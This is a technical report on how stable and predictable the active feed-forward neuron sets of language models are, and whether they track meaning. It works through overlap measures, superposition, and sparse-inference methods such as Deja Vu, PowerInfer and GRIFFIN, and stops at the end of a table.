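# Whether the neurons a language model activates are stable and predictable from the meaning of its input

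## Feed-forward neurons and how overlap between active sets is measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token in a text. Tokens are the units that software splits text into before the model processes it, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries, and pass the vectors through a stack of similar blocks.

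Each block contains thousands of simple units called neurons. For any one token, some neurons output large numbers while most output small ones. Engineers want to know which neurons have large outputs because a computer could save time by skipping those that hardly contribute. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, want to know because neurons that respond strongly whenever a text concerns contract law may have something to do with that subject. Both uses depend on how stable the set of strongly responding neurons is, and on whether the text's meaning determines that set or something else does, such as the text's vocabulary or a fixed property of the network.

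### Inside a transformer block

A block has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for the word "bank" comes to reflect whether the words before it concern rivers or loans. The feed-forward layer then processes every token's vector separately, with the same weights at each position. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, and the running total, which researchers call the residual stream, goes on to the next block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research:

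$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{FF}(h').$$

They omit a rescaling step called layer normalisation, and so do the formulas below.

The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, but attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into that vector. The neurons active at the fortieth word of a text can therefore depend on all forty words, and neighbouring tokens can activate similar neurons just because their vectors contain much of the same context.

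The layer itself widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and narrows the result again. In its plain form,

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\;W_1x+b_1)+b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector with $d$ entries, and $W_1$ is a table of weights that turns it into a middle vector with $m$ entries, where $m$ is commonly about $4d$. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, acts on each of the $m$ entries separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ entries. A neuron is one entry of the middle vector, taken after the ReLU and before $W_2$, and its activation is the value of that entry for a given token. The 16-layer model that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* has $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 4{,}096$, so it has 65,536 neurons. They also report that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's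 parameters.

Most recent models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several designs, among them SwiGLU, which Llama 3 and many other models have since adopted:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\bigl(\mathrm{Swish}(W_g x)\odot W_u x\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now has two sets of incoming weights, a row of the gate matrix $W_g$ and a row of the up-projection $W_u$, and its activation is the product of the values they produce. The gated layer has three weight matrices and the plain one has two, so Shazeer cut the gated layer's width by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair.

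Either layer can be rewritten as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,v_i + b_2 .$$

The vector $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_2$. After training it is fixed, and only the activation $a_i(x)$ varies with the text. In the plain layer, the activation is $\max(0,\,k_i\cdot x+b_i)$, where $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_1$. In the gated layer, it is $\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_g$ and $W_u$. (SwiGLU layers usually have no $b_2$.) Geva and colleagues call $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value, by analogy with a memory. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input, and the value is what the neuron adds to the token's vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) applies the same decomposition to SwiGLU.

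A neuron's activation alone doesn't determine how much it changes the output. Its contribution to the sum has length $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, so a modest activation with a long $v_i$ can change the output more than a large activation with a short one. Most of the work on active sets ranks neurons by $a_i$ and leaves out $v_i$, though Ye and colleagues try a version that corrects for this.

### When a neuron counts as active

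ReLU sends every negative number to exactly zero, so a neuron whose weighted input is below zero adds nothing, and a computer can skip it without any error. In a sample of 4,000 texts, Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer had a non-zero activation. Larger ReLU models can be sparser. *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (Dong, Chen and Chi, 2024) cites a measurement of Meta's OPT-175B in which fewer than 5% of neurons had a non-zero activation for a given token.

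Swish has no such flat stretch. It equals zero only at $z=0$. For large negative $z$ it approaches zero without reaching it, and is about −0.03 at $z=-5$ and about −0.0005 at $z=-10$. A gated activation is the product of two numbers that are almost never exactly zero, so it is almost never zero either. Calling a neuron "active" therefore requires a rule for which activations count.

The rule for deciding which neurons are active affects which ones are counted. Take a layer of five neurons with activations 6.0, −3.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If "active" means above zero, four neurons qualify, but the one with the second strongest response, −3.0, is left out. Taking the top two by value also leaves it out and selects 6.0 and 0.6, while taking the top two by magnitude selects 6.0 and −3.0. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues,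 2025) uses the smallest group of neurons whose absolute activations add up to a chosen share of the layer's total. A share of 90% also selects 6.0 and −3.0 here, but on another token it might select one neuron or four.

Negative activations also occur outside this toy case. In a gated layer, when the up-projection is negative and the gate is strongly positive, their product can be a large negative number. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations correspond to two different input directions, roughly at right angles, and push the output in opposite directions along $v_i$. The paper therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. Ranking neurons by magnitude merges these units, while ranking by signed value drops the negative one.

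Researchers also differ on how many neurons to keep. Ye and colleagues mostly keep 10 per token, Shabalin and Piotrowski keep about 50, and work aimed at speed often keeps 20% or even half of the layer. A small set can represent the layer poorly because the many weak neurons matter a good deal in aggregate. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the ten strongest neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance that Ye and colleagues measured. Szatkowski and colleagues choose the number based on the model's performance. They zero out increasing shares of the weaker activations and record the largest share they can remove while keeping accuracy at or above 99% of its original level.

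All this applies to a single token. Comparing whole texts requires merging the tokens' results into one set per text, for instance by averaging each neuron's activation over the text or by counting how often it ranks among the strongest. The CoreInfer method uses such counts to identify "core neurons".

### Steady, predictable, related to meaning

People often confuse three claims about the active set: that it stays steady across the tokens of one text, that a program can predict it before the layer computes it, and that it resembles the active sets of texts with similar meaning. Each can be true while the others are false.

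Steadiness means that the tokens within a text activate largely the same neurons. Dong and colleagues found this in many models and named it flocking. If much of the active set consisted of always-active neurons, which respond strongly to nearly every input, flocking would follow trivially and carry no information about the text. It could also arise because each text activates its own set of neurons for reasons unrelated to what the text is about.

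The active set is a fixed function of the vector $x$ that enters the layer, so it can be predicted perfectly by doing the layer's own arithmetic. Predicting it with less computation is mainly an engineering problem. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, computing the activations of a gated layer exactly takes over two-thirds of the layer's computation, so several methods train a small extra network to guess which neurons the computer can skip. Such a network may succeed even if the active set changes completely from one token to the next. Its success shows that $x$ contains the information in an accessible form, but does not show that meaning determines the set, because $x$ also encodes the token's identity, its position, its grammar and much else.

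The claim that texts with similar meanings activate similar sets of neurons is the most interesting one for interpretability and the hardest to establish. If a layer's active set depended only on the current word, a lookup table would predict it without error, and the set would change sharply from token to token. Two texts on contract law would still have similar sets when pooled over all their tokens, because both are full of words like "party", "clause" and "breach". To attribute the similarity to meaning, an experiment needs texts that have similar meanings but different words, or similar words but different meanings.

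### Overlap and its chance level

Jaccard similarity, which this report calls overlap, is the usual measure of how alike two active sets are. It is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Overlap runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 200 neurons that share 133, about two-thirds of each set, have an overlap of only about 0.5, because the 133 shared neurons are divided by the 267 in the union.

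Two sets picked blindly will share some neurons too. Suppose each contains a fraction $p$ of the layer, drawn at random and independently. A given neuron lands in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p-p^2$. In a layer with thousands of neurons the overlap will lie very close to the ratio of the two:

$$J_{\text{chance}}=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.11 at $p=0.2$, 0.33 at $p=0.5$ and 0.67 at $p=0.8$. An overlap of 0.35 is therefore about three times the chance level when each set holds a fifth of the layer, but barely above it when each holds half. Figures from studies with different cut-offs can't be compared directly.

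If a rule lets the size of the active set vary, a difference in size also limits the overlap. Under the above-zero rule, one text might activate 10% of a ReLU layer and another 50%, the ends of the range Geva and colleagues observed. Even if the larger set contained every neuron in the smaller one, the overlap would be only 0.2.

Random drawing is too weak a baseline because some neurons activate more readily than others. Two active sets of 200 neurons drawn at random from 1,000 would share about 40, giving an overlap of 40/360, or 0.11. If the same 100 neurons are always active and each set's other 100 are drawn at random from the remaining 900, the random parts share about 11 neurons (100 × 100 / 900), so the sets share about 111 in total. Their union contains 400 − 111 = 289 neurons, and the overlap is 0.38. This is more than three times the chance level, even though the neurons were chosen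 without regard to meaning.

Smaller differences in how often neurons are active also raise the overlap, but by less. If neuron $i$ is active on a fraction $f_i$ of all texts, two unrelated texts share on average $\sum_i f_i^2$ neurons. For a given average $f_i$, this sum is smallest when all the $f_i$ are equal. If half of the 1,000 neurons respond to 30% of texts and the other half to 10%, instead of all responding to 20%, the expected number shared rises from 40 to 50 and the overlap from 0.11 to 0.14. Neurons in real layers are never all active equally often, so almost any pair of texts will have an overlap above $p/(2-p)$.

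A better baseline is the overlap between unrelated texts, measured in the same model and layer and under the same rule. In the example with 100 always-active neurons, suppose two paraphrases have an overlap of 0.45. They share about 124 neurons, while unrelated texts, with an overlap of 0.38, would share about 111. That leaves about 13 neurons out of 200 to be explained by meaning or shared wording, a much smaller effect than a comparison with the blind-drawing level of 0.11 would suggest.

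### Setting overlap against meaning and performance

To test whether overlap follows meaning, researchers usually compare it with human ratings of how similar two texts are in meaning. They most often use two collections of sentence pairs. In STS-B (the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark), people scored pairs from news headlines, image captions and forum posts from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) contains about 10,000 pairs, derived mostly from picture and video captions, with human ratings of relatedness from 1 to 5. In both, pairs with high ratings also tend to share many words, so a measure that responded only to vocabulary would score well above zero. For texts without human ratings, researchers use a sentence-embedding model, a network that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors, but this model is also sensitive to shared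 words.

The statistic that connects the ratings with the overlaps is usually a rank correlation. One ranks all pairs by human rating, ranks them again by overlap, and measures how well the two orders agree. For $n$ pairs without ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $j$. It is 1 when the orders match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because it uses only the order, a block of always-active neurons that lifts every overlap does not disturb it, which is a real advantage over quoting a raw overlap. For the same reason it conceals how large the effect is. Overlaps of 0.381, 0.384 and 0.390 for pairs rated 1, 3 and 5 give a perfect correlation of 1, though the active sets have hardly moved.

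Two further measures show whether the neurons in a set matter to the model. The first is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In Shazeer's comparison, in which models filled in missing stretches of text, the plain ReLU layer had a final log-perplexity of 1.677 and SwiGLU 1.636, or perplexities of about 5.3 and 5.1. When a method drops the neurons outside a predicted active set, the rise in perplexity measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

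Ablation is the more targeted test, in which the experimenter overwrites the activations of chosen neurons and observes how the output changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, which is simple but may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a collection of texts. The choice matters particularly for neurons that are always active. Mean ablation keeps such a neuron near its usual level and removes only its variation between texts, whereas zero ablation removes a contribution that later layers may always depend on.

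### Why one neuron need not have one meaning

Even if texts on the same subject reliably activated the same set of neurons, and texts on other subjects activated different sets, the individual neurons might not represent anything. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each of six subjects activates a different one of the six possible pairs. The active pair then always identifies the subject, but each neuron responds to three of the six subjects. If those three are tax law, birdsong and knitting, there is no sensible description of what the neuron represents.

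Interpretability researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition: the neuron must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons or dimensions, and so has to spread features over shared neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite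 directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features packed this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers as its neighbour at about 0.3 of full strength. If most features are absent most of the time, this interference seldom does harm, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of what remains. The number of directions that are almost at right angles increases exponentially with the number of dimensions. That large language models pack features this way on a large scale remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since other researchers have shown that they can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

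Features can lie along any direction, but single neurons are still worth studying because of the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity. In the residual stream, one could rotate the whole coordinate system, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same model, so no single coordinate has a special status. But in the middle of the feed-forward layer, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Since the rotation changes the result, the neuron axes are part of how the layer works. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. They argue that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. It is the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron means something.

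If features do lie across neurons, one can try to recover them by training a second network on the first. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $h$ of activations from the language model, expands it into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and reconstructs $h$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features respond to any one input. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without the second term, a network this wide could just copy its input. Each feature has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and researchers label the feature by inspecting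 the texts on which it responds most strongly.

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give it the input $x$ of a feed-forward layer and train it to match the layer's output, with the loss $\lVert \mathrm{FF}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$. It therefore imitates one step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model. Transcoders are far wider than the layers they imitate; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. Apart from the width and the enforced sparsity, a transcoder is a plain ReLU layer. Its output is also a sum with one fixed vector per unit, so a researcher can compare a transcoder feature with a neuron by the input direction that drives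 each and the vector that each adds.

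## Predicting each token's active neurons from the layer's input

Skipping inactive neurons saves time only if a program can identify them before computing them. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small trained network can do this for OPT, a family of language models from Meta, and much of the later work on sparse inference builds on it. *Deja Vu* worked so well partly because OPT's feed-forward layers use ReLU, and training leaves ReLU layers with very few active neurons.

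### How training makes ReLU layers sparse

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) tracked the share of activations above zero as T5-Base, a text model with 24 feed-forward layers of 3,072 neurons each, was trained. Before training, the share was about half, because random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. After training, it averaged 2.7%, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Deeper and wider versions had lower percentages.

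Nothing in the training objective rewards sparsity. Li and colleagues tested whether it comes from structure in the data by training one image-classifying transformer on photographs with random labels and another on images made of random pixels. In each layer of both networks, fewer than 10% of neurons were active. They also trained a network on an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that it could not memorise them. Its middle layers were denser, with roughly 10% to 20% of neurons active, but still far below one half.

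Li and colleagues therefore suspect the training process itself, and they have a proof for its first moments. Suppose a layer's output is $f=\sum_j a_j v_j$, the target is $y$, and the error is $\tfrac12\lVert f-y\rVert^2$. For an active neuron $i$, the error changes with the activation at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=\langle f-y,\,v_i\rangle = a_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\langle v_j,v_i\rangle-\langle y,v_i\rangle .$$

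At the start of training, the vectors $v_j$ are random, with an average of zero, and unrelated to one another and to the target. The last two terms then average out to zero while the first is positive, so lowering the activation tends to lower the error, roughly because an untrained neuron adds only noise. The proof no longer applies once training has adjusted the $v_j$ to the targets, although in T5 the percentage of active neurons kept falling for some time before levelling off.

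A small active set is thus no evidence by itself that its neurons represent anything in the text. (The experiments with random data used only image models, so for language this is an inference.)

### Deja Vu's predictor

Liu and colleagues first measured how many neurons a model needs to process a token. They ran OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters twice on each input. In the first run they recorded which neurons, and which attention heads (the parallel units within attention), produced large outputs. In the second run they used only those, which left out about 95% of the feed-forward neurons and 80% of the heads for a given token. The models performed about as well as in the first run.

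This test saves no time, since the first run computes everything. To find the active neurons in advance, one has to search the rows $k_i$ of $W_1$ for those with a large inner product with the incoming vector $x$. Standard search software took more than 4 milliseconds per layer of OPT-175B, while the layer itself takes 0.2 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small two-layer network for each feed-forward layer to estimate from the hidden state which neurons will exceed a threshold. The training labels are easy to get, because running the full layer once shows which neurons exceed the threshold, and 500 samples of web text were enough.

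Even a small network takes time to run, so Deja Vu predicts the next layer's active neurons while the current layer is still running. This works because each block changes the residual stream only slightly. In OPT-175B, the vectors entering consecutive layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 from the second layer on, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

With 85% of its feed-forward neurons skipped, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 10.80 on Wikipedia text and 7.74 on web text, compared with 10.82 and 7.72 for the full model. When the system also skipped attention heads, average accuracy on the test tasks held until it skipped 75% of the parameters. At that level, it generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as Nvidia's FasterTransformer library and 4.8 to 6 times as fast as Hugging Face's software.

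### What successful prediction shows

The predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones. These figures are hard to interpret because, if 95% of neurons are inactive, a useless predictor that marks every neuron inactive is right 95% of the time. The unchanged perplexity is much better evidence that the predictors found the neurons that mattered, particularly since selecting neurons at random badly damaged the model.

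The active set changes with the input, and the predictors did more than learn a fixed list of neurons. Liu and colleagues found that static sparsity, which keeps the same parameters for every input, lost far more accuracy than their method for the same saving.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the current token alone determines which neurons are active. They took the token's original embedding, the vector that enters the first layer before attention has added any context, and passed it directly to every later layer to see which neurons it would activate. A model restricted to those neurons lost accuracy even at 50% sparsity, so they concluded that prediction needs context. That is probably right, but a late layer never receives a raw embedding in normal use, so some of the failure may come from the unfamiliar input. A fairer comparison would have been a predictor trained to guess each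 layer's active neurons from the token's identity.

Even if context is necessary, it includes much besides meaning, and the predictor could approximate the first half of a layer just as well if the layer responded only to punctuation. The experiment shows that a low-compute approximation to $W_1x$ is accurate enough to predict which neurons will be active. Deja Vu reports no data on whether texts with the same meaning activate the same neurons.

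### Neurons that are active more often than others

Song, Mi and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea in *PowerInfer* to home computers, whose graphics cards have too little memory to hold a large model. They counted how often each neuron was active over about a million tokens of Wikipedia. In one feed-forward layer of OPT-30B, 26% of the neurons accounted for 80% of all activations. PowerInfer keeps these "hot" neurons on the graphics card and runs the "cold" ones on the ordinary processor. The imbalance was weaker in gated models. In LLaMA2-70B, 43% of the neurons accounted for 80% of activations in a version with ReGLU, a gated layer that uses ReLU in place of Swish, and 69% did in the SwiGLU version.

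Hot neurons are not active on every token, although Song and colleagues describe them as consistently active. On average, 97% of OPT-30B's feed-forward neurons are inactive for a given token. If that average holds in the layer just described, a typical hot neuron is active on about 9% of tokens and a typical cold one on less than 1%. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in T5's first layer, where a few neurons were active on around half of the tokens, about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth, and none was permanently inactive.

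Still, unequal frequencies are enough to inflate overlap. With the OPT-30B frequencies above, two unrelated tokens would have an overlap of about 0.039, which is 2.6 times the 0.015 expected for sets of the same size drawn uniformly at random. In the SwiGLU layer, assuming that half the neurons count as active, the overlap would be 0.36, compared with 0.33 for random sets. Frequencies also vary within the hot and cold groups, which would raise both overlap estimates.

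The effect grows when researchers pool many tokens. Song and colleagues listed the 20% of neurons in a layer of OPT-30B that were active most often on each of several kinds of task, including tests of knowledge, truthfulness and reasoning. The lists overlapped by more than 90%. (If this is the share of each list that recurs in another, it corresponds to a Jaccard similarity above 0.8.) Counting over thousands of tokens averages out most of the differences between tasks and leaves something close to the network's general ranking of neurons by how often they are active. Counting over a long text can do the same to a lesser degree. CoreInfer selects a text's core neurons by counting, so it is susceptible to this problem.

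Liu and colleagues had already suspected such an imbalance because the number of distinct neurons used by a batch of inputs grew more slowly than the batch. This is weaker evidence than the direct count, since some slowing would occur even without an imbalance. Thirty-two random sets, each containing 5% of a layer, would together cover about 81% of it rather than 160%.

### Gated layers are harder to predict

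Most current models no longer use plain ReLU layers, so Deja Vu loses much of its advantage. Song and colleagues found that they could drop 40% of the neurons in Qwen1.5-4B, 43% in LLaMA2-13B and 53% in Yi-34B, all SwiGLU models, while changing perplexity by less than 1%. By comparison, 96% to 98% of activations in the OPT models are exactly zero. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with BLOOM, which uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, and skipped only 30% of its feed-forward neurons.

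*First Activations Matter* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for Deja Vu on LLaMA2-7B, a SwiGLU model. Deja Vu lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.95% to 7.22%. With a slower method that computes the gate and up-projection in full for every token and then drops the weak neurons, the model scored 13.65%. Dropping weak neurons therefore does little harm in this model when they are correctly identified, so Deja Vu's loss probably comes from errors in predicting which neurons are weak. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Deja Vu may also have dropped more neurons.

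Ma and colleagues argue that in models without ReLU, the importance of a weight depends on all the preceding tokens, so a predictor trained on other histories picks the wrong neurons. Their derivation adds up gradients over past inputs, but a feed-forward layer, whether it uses SwiGLU or ReLU, has access to past inputs only through $x$, which the predictor also receives. It seems simpler and more plausible that prediction is harder in these models because a gated activation is the product of two quantities that the predictor has to estimate together, far more neurons matter for each token, and there is no wide range of inputs with exactly zero output, where small errors wouldn't matter.

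The damage also depends on the task. *SIRIUS* (2024) evaluates methods of this kind on text generation and finds that they do well when the model mainly has to understand its prompt, but considerably worse on reasoning, deduction and knowledge. The sparse models often took the same general approach as the full ones, and correcting a few tokens was enough to recover the original performance. Perplexity can therefore change only slightly even when a few wrong tokens make the whole answer wrong.

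### Restoring accuracy with a constant vector

More recent work accepts that sparse models lose something and tries to put it back. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, start from TEAL, a method that needs no predictor. TEAL sets to zero every entry below a threshold in the vector entering a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the feed-forward layer. Xu and colleagues then add a learned vector $\alpha$, which they call a spontaneous neuron:

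$$Y = W\,S(X)+W\alpha .$$

Here $X$ is the incoming vector and $S(X)$ is the same vector with its small entries set to zero. The vector $\alpha$ is the same for every input. Xu and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and train only the $\alpha$ vectors, so that the sparse model's output probabilities match the full model's. Afterwards $W\alpha$ is just a constant that the computer adds, at no measurable cost in speed. They tested the method with half of the entries set to zero:

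| Model | Full model | Half the entries zeroed | With constant vectors | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | 12.14 | 17.03 | 15.43 | 33% |
| Llama3-8B | 6.75 | 8.34 | 7.83 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.49 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.99 | 9.75 | 9.26 | 64% |

The middle columns give perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the last column is calculated from them. Xu and colleagues trained $\alpha$ on text from the same collection, but when they trained it on web text, Llama3-8B still reached a perplexity of 7.95. The gain on question-answering was smaller. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the full Llama3-8B scored 68.1%, the sparse version 59.7% and the corrected sparse version 61.0%.

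That a constant helps at all is informative. Let $e$ be the part of the output that the zeroed entries would have supplied, and $\bar e$ its average over inputs. For any constant vector $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert e-c\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert e-\bar e\rVert^2+\lVert\bar e-c\rVert^2 .$$

The best constant is $\bar e$, which doesn't reduce the variation around the average. If adding a constant brings the model closer to its original behaviour, the discarded activations probably had a nonzero average effect. The trained vectors don't match $\bar e$ exactly, because Xu and colleagues trained the vectors in all layers together on the final output, where a constant in one layer can compensate for errors in another.

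Much of the benefit came from the feed-forward layer's last matrix, whose input is the vector of neuron activations. In Llama3-1B, using constants only there worked about as well as using them everywhere. This suggests that the activations have a steady component among the weak neurons, which are distinct from the frequently active ones that PowerInfer identified. For example, a neuron whose activation always lies between 0.04 and 0.06 adds almost the same vector to every token, but a comparison of active sets with a threshold of 0.1 would miss it.

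The learned $\alpha$ can't identify these neurons, because the last matrix has more columns than rows and many different $\alpha$ therefore produce the same $W\alpha$. Xu and colleagues found that training a constant output vector directly, without going through $W$, gave a perplexity of 17.07 in Llama3-1B, no better than leaving it out. They conclude that the correction has to pass through the model's existing activations. For the last feed-forward matrix, however, $W\alpha$ can normally equal any output vector, so the difference between the two methods there more likely comes from how training proceeds than from what a constant can express.

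They added a constant because few entries stay above the threshold throughout a text. The share of entries active on every token falls roughly exponentially as the text gets longer, and even with only 10% of entries zeroed, they found it hard to identify any that never drop out. But requiring a neuron to be active on every token is a very strict test of stability. If a neuron has an independent 99% chance of being active on each token, it has only a 30% chance of being active on all of 120 tokens. The set of active neurons can therefore be nearly the same at every token even if very few neurons are active throughout the text.

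## Neurons that stay active through a text, even a shuffled one

Deja Vu predicts the active set again for each token. If that set hardly changes within a text, a program can instead choose a set of neurons based on the prompt and use only those for the whole answer. Dong and colleagues do this with a method called GRIFFIN, which needs no training or extra network. They also looked at text without meaning, where the active neurons seemed at least as steady.

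### How GRIFFIN chooses its neurons

The model first reads the prompt with all its neurons. In each feed-forward layer this produces a table of activations, with one row per token and one column per neuron. Let $z_{t,i}$ be the activation of neuron $i$ on token $t$, and $S$ the number of tokens in the prompt. GRIFFIN divides each row by its length, so that the squares of every token's activations add up to 1, and then scores each neuron by the length of its column:

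$$\bar z_{t,i}=\frac{z_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_{t,j}^2}},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{S}\bar z_{t,i}^{\,2}} .$$

GRIFFIN keeps the neurons with the highest scores, usually half of the layer, and removes the other neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices. The model generates its entire answer with these smaller matrices. GRIFFIN selects the neurons again for each new prompt.

The scaling prevents a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the scores. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and a layer has three neurons, with activations (30, 40, 0) on the first token and (0.6, 0, 0.8) on the second. Without scaling, neuron 2 scores highest, because the first token's activations are fifty times as large as the second's. Scaling changes the activations to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Neuron 1, which is fairly strong on both tokens, then scores highest at 0.85, and the other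 two score 0.80.

Squaring removes the sign, so a strongly negative activation counts as much as a strongly positive one. The score leaves out the length of $v_i$, the vector that the neuron adds to the output. A high score doesn't guarantee that the neuron is steadily active, because the square of $s_i$ is the sum of the neuron's shares of each token's total squared activation. A sum of 10 can come from 1,000 tokens at 1% each or from 20 tokens at 50% each.

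Dong and colleagues looked for this steadiness in heat maps with one row per token and one column per neuron. A neuron that is relatively strong throughout the text appears as a vertical streak. They found such streaks in almost every layer of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, although the two models use different nonlinear functions. The streaks are sharper in Gemma than in Llama 2, where activation is spread over more neurons.

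GRIFFIN's performance is indirect evidence that the same neurons remain useful. Using only half of its feed-forward neurons lowered Llama 2 7B's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, from 77.35 to 77.18. Gemma 7B generated long answers 1.29 times as fast, but its score on QASPER, which asks questions about research papers, fell further, from 30.78 to 27.37. Performance depends heavily on which half the model keeps, since Gemma could no longer write usable summaries when Dong and colleagues instead kept the neurons with the largest weights, regardless of the prompt.

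GRIFFIN's multiple-choice results are a weaker test. A model answers such a question from the last token of the prompt, so the full model processed everything before that token and the smaller model processed only the last token. Good scores therefore show only that the chosen neurons suffice for one more token. Over longer stretches, the chosen neurons gradually become less suitable. On Wikipedia text, GRIFFIN's perplexity was closest to the full model's when the prompt was long and the generated part was short.

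### One set per text or one set for all

Always-active neurons could produce the streaks on their own. To check for this, Dong and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons for each Wikipedia passage in a sample and computed the overlap between every pair of passages. The overlaps, which they show only as a graph, were low in the vast majority of layers of both models unless the sets of neurons were large. Chance alone would make the overlap increase with set size. If always-active neurons made up most of the active set, unrelated passages would also have a high overlap when the sets were small. Much of the steadiness is therefore specific to the text.

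A second experiment measures how much this affects the output on XSum, a task in which a model summarises a BBC news article in one sentence. Rouge-1 scores the summary by the single words it shares with one written by a person. Each prompt contained one worked example, then the article to summarise. The full model processed the prompt in every case, and only the generation step used fewer neurons. The percentages in the table are calculated from the scores.

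| Neurons used to write the summary | Llama 2 7B | Share of loss recovered | Gemma 7B | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.15 | 100% | 26.86 | 100% |
| Half, chosen from each prompt | 24.75 | 38% | 25.86 | 77% |
| Half, shared by 4 prompts | 24.26 | 25% | 25.01 | 58% |
| Half, shared by 16 prompts | 23.75 | 12% | 24.37 | 43% |
| Half, fixed for the whole dataset | 23.28 | 0% | 22.48 | 0% |
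| Half, chosen from the worked example alone | 21.11 | none | 19.76 | none |

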